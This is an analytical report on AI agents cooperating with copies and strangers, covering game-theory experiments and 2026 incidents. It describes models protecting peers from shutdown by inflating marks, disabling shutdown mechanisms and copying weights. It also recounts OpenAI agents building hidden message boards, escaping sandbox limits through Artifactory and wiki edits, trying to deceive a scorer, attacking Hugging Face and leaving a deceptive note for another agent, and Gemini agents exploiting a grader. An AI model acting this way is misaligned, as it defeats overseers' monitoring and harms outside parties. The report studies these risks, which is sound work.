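Each player earns 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if both keep everything. If only one contributes everything, it earns 8 and the other earns 18. For each point contributed, the giver loses 0.2 points and the other player gains 0.8, so a player that wants only its own points does best in any single round by contributing nothing.

The first experiment paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. Some models had instructions to put collective welfare first, some had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and some had only the rules. Each combination played 100 games in which the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent" and 100 in which it falsely described the opponent as the same model. For example, Sonnet 4 was told it was playing Sonnet 4 when its opponent was GPT-4o.

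The second experiment repeated the first with reworded prompts that didn't ask for reasoning or restate the rules and the opponent's name before every round. The table shows the average change in a model's contribution when the prompt named the model itself as the opponent. Results from the first experiment are before the slash, and those from the second are after it.

| Model | Both told to put the group first | Both given only the rules | Both told to be selfish |
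|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 / −0.47 | +0.51 / +0.30 | +2.98 / +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 / −0.26 | +0.47 / +0.18 | +3.25 / +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 / +0.35 | +0.19 / −0.17 | +1.96 / −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 / −0.08 | +0.11 / −0.40 | +2.64 / −0.63 |

In the first experiment, models gave less to a supposed copy when told to be generous and more when told to be selfish. When the prompt contained only the rules, the opponent's name made little difference. Most of the effect disappeared in the second experiment, and it often reversed for Llama 4 and Qwen3. The reminders may partly explain this. In one game, Sonnet 4 wrote that it had now received the seventh reminder, "with increasing emphasis on the competitive framing".

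A third experiment used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under the same instructions in 50 games per condition. For each point contributed, the giver lost 0.6 points and the other three gained 0.4 each. With the group-first prompt, Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more per round when told that the others were also Sonnet 4, but the selfish prompt produced no significant difference. Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 points more with the group-first prompt and significantly less with the selfish one. Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more with the selfish prompt, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

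These results show that a model's own name in the prompt can change its behaviour, but not in a consistent direction. Long and Teplica suspect that the name leads a model to expect an opponent as capable as itself. They did not test telling a model that it was playing a different named model, such as telling Sonnet 4 that it was playing GPT-4o, so naming any well-known model might have a similar effect.

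In 2026 a blogger informally repeated the game with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. The blogger reported the same result as Long and Teplica, with Sol differing only slightly from GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller and older model. The post is weak evidence in either direction because the blogger gave no figures and claimed both that models do not cooperate more with themselves and that knowing they are playing themselves strongly increases cooperation.

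### Copies and strangers in one-shot games

In a repeated game, a model may cooperate to get something back later. A one-shot game removes that motive. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the defector gets 3. The researchers told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%, and that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points. Each model made ten decisions at each similarity level.

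With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. At 100% similarity, six of the nine always cooperated: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

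A simple calculation explains much of this. Suppose an agent expects its partner to defect, but thinks that if it decides to cooperate, the partner will do the same with probability $b$. Cooperating then earns $2b$ on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when $b$ exceeds 0.5. If each player also gets 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, cooperating earns $5b$ on average and the threshold falls to 0.2. With those payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the stated similarity reached 10% to 30%.

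The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for their own benefit. Another language model searched this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification and regularly found the pursuit of the agent's own score, but seldom concern for the players' combined score. At high similarity, up to 96% of the texts contained the argument that two players who reason alike will choose alike, so each should make the choice that is best if both make it. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker that its own choice couldn't affect, and on that view defecting always earns more.

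If models cooperate with copies because they expect a copy to choose as they do, they should cooperate as much with any partner that reasons alike. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. When the partner's choices would match their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. Their cooperation therefore depended on how they expected the partner to act, rather than on whether it was a copy.

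Models do not check this inference very carefully. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which do not predict how an agent will play. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but at a score of 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds of the time.

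The models cooperated much less in a three-player public goods game than they did in pairs, even though the same calculation again gives a threshold of 50%. Results from pairs may therefore overstate how readily a large group of copies would cooperate on this basis.

Copies that make the same choice can also all defect. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their overall rewards. Training on individual scores pushed Kimi towards the same outcome in the twin prisoner's dilemmas.

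### Whether models recognise their own output

In most of these games, the prompt told the model who its partner was. Agents at work may have to infer their partner's identity from a note or a file, and the evidence that they can do this is mixed. In one of several studies from 2023 and 2024 that Long and Teplica summarise, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models without special training. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models also rated their own summaries more highly.

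Davidson and colleagues used a harder test in which a model wrote a question, saw several answers to it and had to pick its own. No model did this consistently. The models seemed to choose whichever answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it. This could look like self-recognition if a model usually judges its own answers best. All of these studies used models that are now old.

Models may also overestimate how similar other models are to them. Kundu and colleagues showed five models one another's answers and reasoning on four sets of questions and asked how similar the other agent was. The ratings were generally between 62% and 99% across models and question sets. They were high even for very hard academic questions, where comparing the answers directly showed much less agreement. Ratings fell when the models saw only the answers without the reasoning. When the models then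 played the prisoner's dilemma with these ratings in the prompt, they achieved between 40% and 80% of the possible gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A model that treats a different model as a near-copy could cooperate with it for the same reasons it would cooperate with an actual copy.

### When helping costs nothing

Helping in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the helper's score unless the partner responds. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which helping didn't lower the helper's score. Ten copies of one model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces, most of which other copies held. A public list showed which copy had each piece. Over 20 rounds, a copy could ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without penalty. Sending a piece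 earned the sender nothing, but the sender also kept the piece. All ten copies were prompted to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

A simple program that always asked, always sent and submitted immediately completed about 204 tasks. The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out why the models did worse. The table gives results as shares of the program's total.

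| Model | Normal play | Software makes all the requests | Software answers all the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Copies of o3 could do the tasks when software supplied the information, but they often failed to supply it to one another. The researchers read 8,807 private thoughts and concluded that the weaker teams withheld information deliberately. Copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro, by contrast, sent more pieces of information than were requested.

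The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In normal play its copies answered 95% of requests, yet the team did far worse when software issued the requests. The copies may have been willing to help but bad at handling a large number of requests. Yadav and colleagues also found that a 10% bonus for sharing improved the results of models that withheld information. Such a small reward would matter little to an agent that was firmly opposed to helping.

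The experiment shows that copies of the same model don't always help each other, even when the helper loses nothing and the instructions ask for help. Because every team consisted of copies of one model, the experiment can't show whether copies share more or less than different models would.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, reported that models sometimes protected another model without being asked and against their instructions. The study tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. All of them showed the behaviour in some form. They gave the other model better marks than it deserved, disabled the mechanism that would shut it down, pretended to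 comply while they thought someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server.

The highest rates reached 99%, but rates varied widely between conditions. Models protected a peer more often if their records described it as cooperative. According to Lifeboat's summary of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash tampered with a peer's shutdown 15% of the time when the peer was uncooperative and almost 100% of the time when it was cooperative. Models also tried harder to protect themselves when a peer was present.

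A follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, explains that the model and its peer in the original scenarios had the same family name, such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2". The peer was not a running copy, and the model knew about it only from notes in its memory about games they had supposedly played. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both had a peer called Gemini, so the shared name didn't mean that the peer had the same weights. The original rates therefore can't show whether a shared identity matters. The follow-up tested this by giving some models peers named Claude, Gemini, Llama or the fictional "Alpha".

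One objection is that the models were imitating people. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says that models learn from human writing and that "humans are protective by default". Other critics suggested that the models may have recognised the scenarios as artificial. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the team had never claimed that models have a genuine motive to protect each other, and had used "peer-preservation" as a name for the outcome.

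According to this reply, the models could be imitating people. That would also explain why they protected cooperative peers more, since people treat their friends better too. But the behavior is a problem for overseers whatever its cause, because a model that gives another model false marks is useless as its monitor.

Dawn Song, who led the study, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) contrasts this with earlier shutdown tests. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models in those tests almost never schemed to preserve themselves when the prompt lacked that emphasis. If Song is right, models can protect their peers without being told that the task is important.

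### Forty-five agents with a shared forum

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents were given the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. The agents also reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. Anthropic compared this group with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

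With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 while processing 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, the independent agents were confined to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable for the same number of tokens. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. A fairer test would let the independent agents search the same code as the swarm.

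The swarm organised itself to some extent, with agents building tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common. A swarm running the less capable Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. But this was an easy setting for cooperation, because the instructions encouraged coordination and one agent's missed flaw did not spoil another's work.

Agents coordinated much less well when their work was connected. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game together. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the code when running Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still completed a high proportion of their changes,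 and all the finished games were poor.

The agents also had trouble pooling what they knew. In another test, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

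Conflicting instructions could turn copies against each other, as in the codebase experiment that Anderson describes. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, using three copies that did not know about one another at first. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to decide which programming language was fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

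### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments shows whether training agents together makes a model favour its copies. To find out, researchers would have to test one model with copies and with strangers, both before and after multi-agent training. Suppose that before training, the model contributes 5 points a round in the public goods game with either group. If it contributes 8 with either group afterwards, training has made it more cooperative in general. If it contributes 8 with copies but still 5 with strangers, training has taught it to favour copies.

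The test would also need to separate the effect of the partner's actual identity from the effect of what the model is told about it, for example by sometimes labelling a copy as a stranger and a stranger as a copy. Comparing the model with another version trained for as long on tasks it does alone would show how much of the change came from additional training of any kind.

No published study appears to have compared how a model treats copies and strangers before and after multi-agent training. The Kimi experiment tested a model before and after training, but in a game that rewarded defecting against copies. Zarov and colleagues found more offers of help as team training progressed, but they did not compare copies with strangers. The blogger's comparison of Sol with GPT-4.1-nano can't isolate the effect of multi-agent training because the two models differ in many other ways. A developer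 that has kept a version of its model from before such training could run the comparison on games like these, but outside researchers would need access to both versions.

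## Unplanned messaging between agents in training and in other tests

The closest thing to a before-and-after record comes from OpenAI, whose agents began leaving each other messages during reinforcement learning. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release, including IM1, the internal model behind most of the July hacking. Many of the training environments gave agents no internet access and no means of communicating, but agents found ways to get online and message each other.

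### From a stray file to a message board

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for alternatives, the agent tried to make Artifactory, the shared package service, fetch the files. The attempt failed, but it accidentally left a file in Artifactory.

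Accounts of the starting date differ. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, relays a conference talk in which OpenAI staff traced the origin to May 7. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. The first known message came after both dates.

On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and wrote a note to Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It did not expect much to come of this, since its reasoning about leaving such a note ended with "but likely no".

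On May 13, an agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. This agent could reach the internet through a controlled service, so it searched public websites and then Hugging Face, where it used an exposed login token. OpenAI does not report that any agent answered the note. But other agents exploring Artifactory that day began finding notes that asked for information or resources, and over time they added their own requests and exchanged messages. They already had the shared login, so they didn't need to break into anything.

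By May 26, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly thanks to information on the message board. This is the earliest dated case in OpenAI's account of one agent's post helping another. The first confirmed two-way coordination message on a second Artifactory service dates from June 17, and the first evidence of agents giving each other exact instructions for the internet technique dates from June 26. This is roughly the order to expect if agents gain more from asking for and reading information than from giving it. However, these are the earliest cases investigators confirmed, and agents may have replied to one another sooner.

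By late June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were also using the board. An OpenAI team had seen an agent use it in late May, and on June 27 a security alert led responders to the evaluation. On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. The agents' heavy use of Artifactory then caused an outage late on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline the next day and started a rebuilt version on July 6. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect.

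The rebuild removed the messages but did not change the models' weights, and IM1 agents had a new board by July 8. They may have learned in training to look for a shared place to write, or they may have worked out the idea independently, as the agent on May 12 apparently did.

### What OpenAI measured afterwards

After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and evaluation attempts, using automated monitors it had improved to catch similar behaviour. The monitors examined the agents' written reasoning, actions and final outputs. OpenAI reported that in one training run that contributed to IM1, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

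The overall rate of unauthorised communication can stay flat while serious cases rise sharply, if the mix of cases changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 attempts involve unauthorised communication throughout the run, but the serious cases among them rise from 2 to 10. The overall rate stays at 0.1%, while the serious rate grows fivefold, to 0.01%. OpenAI describes communication through side channels in training as rare and plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so the sharp rise is a large relative increase in something that few agents did.

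A review after the fact can judge the whole run by one standard, which live alerts can't do if the monitor keeps changing. The monitor will still make mistakes. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of real cases that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of other attempts that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other attempts. When the true rate rises from 2 to 10 per 100,000, the measured rate rises only from about 12 to 19. Constant error rates make a real increase look smaller and can't produce an apparent increase by themselves, but changing error rates could. For example, if agents began to write more openly about each other, the monitor would catch more cases even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

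The rate also depends on what agents find around them. An agent that finds a busy message board has more to reply to than one that finds a single file. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings more as training went on, so more of them would have found other agents' files even if they were no more inclined to share.

A developer could separate these effects by running saved versions of the model from early and late in training in the same environment, with the same files. If the later version shared more data, that would show training had changed the model. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Its measurements also don't show how often a message changed what the recipient did, so they are a better measure of attempts to communicate than of help.

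### Generalisation and reinforcement

OpenAI traces the messaging to how it trains agents. In some training, agents have an official collaboration tool for working with subagents. IM1's training was meant to improve collaboration between agents, along with persistence and other abilities. OpenAI believes that agents carried the habit of collaborating over to tasks where they did not have the tool, and it says that training then reinforced the habit.

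The communication usually began when an agent wrote a note in a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent found the note, concluded that other agents were present, and began using the same system to contact them. OpenAI illustrates this with a hypothetical message that it calls highly representative. In it, an agent posts its answer to one question and asks for the answer to another, which looks more like a trade than a sacrifice.

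OpenAI could observe much of this directly, including the notes, the agents' written conclusions about each other and the sharing of data. The link to the collaboration tool is an inference. Testing it would require two versions of a model trained the same way, except that one never had the tool. If both used side channels equally often, the tool would not be the cause. The answer matters for other developers too, since many of them train agents to delegate.

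The evidence for generalisation would also differ from the evidence for reinforcement. If training reinforced messaging directly, attempts that included messages must have tended to score above the baseline. OpenAI describes an agent receiving a positive reward for a different behaviour, copying a hidden reference program into its answer. For messaging, it reports that reinforcement occurred but gives no scores. Generalisation doesn't require messages to be rewarded. If agents kept practising with the official tool during the same run, the updates from that practice changed the same weights and could have made messaging more common elsewhere.

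Training is slow to remove a habit that reduces reward only slightly, and slower still if the habit is rare. This helps explain why such a habit might survive, but a sharp rise in its frequency must have another cause.

The push to share data could come from the official tool, from favours that other agents returned, or from a team reward. It could also come from the credit mistake described earlier, in which training strengthens posting along with reading. OpenAI could narrow this down by comparing the scores, which it presumably still has, of attempts that only read messages and attempts that also shared data. If sharing noticeably lowered an attempt's score but still became more common over a long run, individual reward would be a poor explanation.

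### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The most important missing fact is how OpenAI rewarded the agents. It has not disclosed whether agents that worked together through the official tool received a shared score, whether agents on separate tasks ever did, or what baseline it subtracted from their rewards. As the earlier example of eight copies showed, a team reward can encourage help that an individual reward discourages. Without these details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether sharing rose because of the reward or despite it. Anderson notes that public information about the leading developers shows only subagent training, in which agents need not have their own scores.

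OpenAI has also not disclosed how many agents used the board in May and June, or which of its research models wrote the first notes. The agents of May 12 and 13 were probably copies or near-copies of one model, because they belonged to the same experiment. Training changes the weights between rounds, so an agent that starts a day later may run on a slightly different version.

No report from those two months describes an agent lowering its own score to help another. Forlini's account of the talk raises a further doubt, because it describes a model that created several agents to work on a task. Those agents would have been subagents on one job, with little to lose by cooperating. OpenAI's later technical report describes agents in separate environments and training runs, and it deserves more weight because it is detailed and first-hand.

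The account of how messaging began relies on OpenAI's own review and has no outside confirmation. Wijk and colleagues focused on July 7 to 13 and treated the earlier incidents from training as out of scope.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

OpenAI agents were also leaving messages on the public internet at this time. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three other researchers had found the posts while searching for signs of unauthorised agents. The agents were looking up information online over several rounds. They were allowed to read websites but not write to them, and got around this by using old wiki software that accepts edits through the same kind of request that loads a page.

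The agents communicated mainly through DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. According to the researchers' timeline, as summarised in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), agents posted test links on another wiki on May 11 and lists of links on DseWiki from May 24. On June 2 a human moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity surged on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. When agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2.

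In *Import AI 472*, Clark quotes the researchers' best guess that agents asked for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the task did not tell them to collaborate, and some agents left instructions for agents that arrived later. The researchers use "collude" to mean cooperating for an advantage in a way the developers did not intend. Sharing test answers also counts as collusion in the narrower sense used here.

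OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company classed the incident as misalignment. OpenAI has not publicly named the model, so nobody outside the company can be sure that the agents were copies of the same one. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counted 3,700 different names among the posts, but the agents chose these names themselves, and one agent could have used several. The agents were likely copies because many of them were working on similar tasks, but they could also have been a mixture of different models or successive versions of one model.

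How much the agents gave up to help each other is just as uncertain. Willison reads the messages as showing that tasks had a time limit. If so, every post used time that the agent could have spent on its own questions. But posting a finished answer is quick, and an agent could also use the wiki as its own notebook or get answers from others in return. The backup pages may also have helped the agents that made them, because they protected information those agents might need later. The researchers had the posts but not the agents' private reasoning or scores, so they could not tell whether an agent gave something up to help others or just kept its notes in public.

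It isn't known how so many agents came to use the same wiki. Willison suggests that training may have built its location into the weights, so that new agents could go straight to it. A simpler explanation for part of it is that copies that reason alike could have arrived at the same software independently, much as copies trained together choose the same lever. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from a different developer, which old forums and wikis might accept edits in this way, it listed UseModWiki, the type of software involved, second among the wikis. This doesn't explain why the agents chose one obscure German site.

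Agents may have found DseWiki by trial and error. A few days after the first report, Fortune (2026) wrote that the researchers had found activity on twelve more websites, some of it before and some after the period they had first described. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the agents "tried a variety of venues". A site that worked would have collected messages, which later agents could have found by searching the web. OpenAI could test Willison's idea by removing all traces of the messages and giving the same task to new agents. If the new agents still went straight to DseWiki, they must have learned the location in training.

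The wiki appears to be a separate case from the Artifactory board. The researchers think a different group of agents was probably responsible, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI agents therefore seem to have improvised message boards on at least two kinds of task within a few weeks. But if both groups came from models with similar training, the two cases are not independent evidence about the effects of that training.

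### Agents that found one another on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw contact between agents that mostly ran on another company's model. From July 25 to 28, 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests took harmful actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

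One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. They were working on the same challenge and could search the same websites, which made it easier for them to find each other's work.

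According to a summary of AISI's technical report by the security company NeuralTrust, an earlier agent had created a GitHub account and posted its access token publicly as part of its set-up. Agents in other runs found the token and used the account. Some thought the account's creator was a competitor in the same challenge, while others recognised it as another instance of themselves. One agent wrote informal ground rules for everyone using the shared files.

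At least some of these agents were copies, since NeuralTrust describes separate instances of the same model. Different models may also have come into contact, since TechSpot reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created. An agent that steals access to an account may benefit from another agent's work, but the account's owner has not helped it. Any benefit from the exposed token is also a by-product, because the first agent posted the token for its own purposes. The offer to collaborate and the instructions for reuse are better evidence of intentional help, although neither seems to have required much of the agent.

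Some messages were deceptive. In the most serious run, an agent was trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A diagram reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that it left a message for the next AI agent, falsely claiming that the code had been approved and was waiting for somebody to add it. An agent that believed this might have finished the attack without realising what it was doing.

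The case suggests that agents can make unplanned contact without OpenAI's training. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains subagents, but this is unconfirmed, so the UK case can't yet be used to separate the effects of such training from those of general persistence on hard tasks. AISI believes the difficulty of the tasks contributed. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and that it can't be certain when an agent knew its targets were real.

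### A comparison with planned channels

A Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes answers some of the questions these cases leave open, because its agents all ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had official ways to communicate. One hundred agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had a public message board, private messages and a library that automatically published every successful submission. Their instructions forbade cheating.

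After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, agents had used it to "solve" the other 34. The method spread first through the library and later through private messages. The software published every successful cheat automatically, so only the private messages could count as deliberate help.

DeepMind classed 14% of the agents as cheats, including some that had hesitated at first, and 24% as whistleblowers. The remaining 62% never noticed the cheating. One whistleblower stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored honest conditions, giving up its chance to solve more problems. This is the clearest sacrifice in any of these cases outside the July incident, and the agent made it to support the organisers' rules, which copies of itself were breaking.

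## What 1,200 OpenAI agents did for one another in July 2026

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations with a rebuilt Artifactory, which no longer contained the earlier message board. In ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the incident, each agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Agents were told in their instructions that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

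The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents could submit the flag and stop once they solved their task, but those with an impossible task and days of budget left kept looking for another way, which often led them to Artifactory. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

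### From one request to 70,000 messages

The board began when an agent called PHASEONE10841 asked for help. Agents usually named themselves after their tasks, and this one had concluded that its task was impossible because the program never used the data that the bug produced. It noticed that other agents were using the same Artifactory service, so it created a folder whose name asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

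According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had used the board by July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. A search for these agents found 1,074 running on IM1, OpenAI's internal research model, and 122 running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the board's users were at most about 6% of the total. They were mostly stuck and had found other agents on the board, so what they did for one another may not be typical of the rest.

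Questions were very common on the first evening, but agents soon posted more information than requests. By July 13 they had posted 19,261 questions or requests, 37,386 messages with information or ideas, and 6,716 results. The count for information and ideas includes greetings and thanks, so it overstates how much they shared. Training did not cause the shift, because the weights did not change during this evaluation, although the earlier arithmetic showed that agents that learn from individual reward should also ask before they give. More likely, agents had little to share until one of them had discovered something.

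### A problem that the agents had in common

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and the public version of the scorer also checks how an agent obtained its flag. OpenAI's version did not, but the agents assumed it did and spent days trying to mislead the automated scorer about how they had obtained their flags.

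Because the agents shared this problem, it is harder to tell whether one was helping the others. A trick that worked on the scorer would have benefited the agent that found it and all the others, so an agent that joined the search may have been acting for itself. Better evidence of helping comes from agents that could not expect to use what they found, because their budget was nearly gone or the experiment would end their run.

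The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of the same search, as agents hoped to find information there about the scorer. On July 10 an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12 for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

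### Handing work to a duplicate

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself as PHASEONE[big]. (The investigators write "[big]" in place of a detail that OpenAI withheld.) It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger remaining budget. It asked for PHASEONE10841's notes and promised credit and collaboration in return. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted its findings as an encoded file. PHASEONE[big] learned from the file that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of source code, so it skipped that step.

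Group-relative training most heavily penalises helping a copy that has the same task, so an agent that had learned this lesson well would be wary of its duplicates. PHASEONE10841 did the opposite, and other agents with identical tasks formed teams. IM1's training may never have included this lesson, so the handover doesn't show that the training failed to teach it.

PHASEONE10841 also lost very little through the handover. It had already stopped trying to solve its task as intended, and its budget was running out. It was still active later that day, when it tested a technique that another agent had posted, so it may have made the handover to benefit from its successor's work. Other agents also passed on information as their runs were ending, when they had even less time to gain from it.

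### Free sharing and rare trades

Agents usually posted their discoveries even when this had no clear benefit for their own tasks. One considered it potentially unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself when so many others had deadlines, although it noted that the task did not include instructions to help other agents and that the board was risky. Another considered investigating a bug for a peer even though this would not help its own task. It reasoned that this could free the peer to find something useful to everyone, so it may have expected to benefit indirectly.

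Some agents made explicit trades. In one, two agents each agreed to keep checking a file they both needed, in case the other crashed. OpenAI also describes agents that offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere. But Wijk and colleagues found that such trades were a very small minority of the activity. Most agents shared without first asking for anything specific in return.

The investigators also looked for free-riding. An agent could have worked only on its own task while encouraging others to do the general research, or persuaded agents with different tasks to work on its task. They noticed neither, although agents did prefer work that would help their own tasks, and a few worked on nothing else. This doesn't rule out less obvious free-riding, in which an agent reads a lot but posts little. Agents also had less reason to free-ride than people in many human groups, since a short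 message took little effort and the sender could still use what it shared.

### Dividing the work

PHASEONE[big] became the board's most important early coordinator. It decided to delegate work rather than do everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Newcomers tended to join an existing line of work without much thought about whether it would help their own task.

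The agents developed rules to avoid getting in each other's way. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, call for a HOLD while it worked, or invite others to VETO a plan. In one team of five, agent B was responsible for a file that the whole team needed. The file disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write to that location. D checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and agreed not to make changes of its own.

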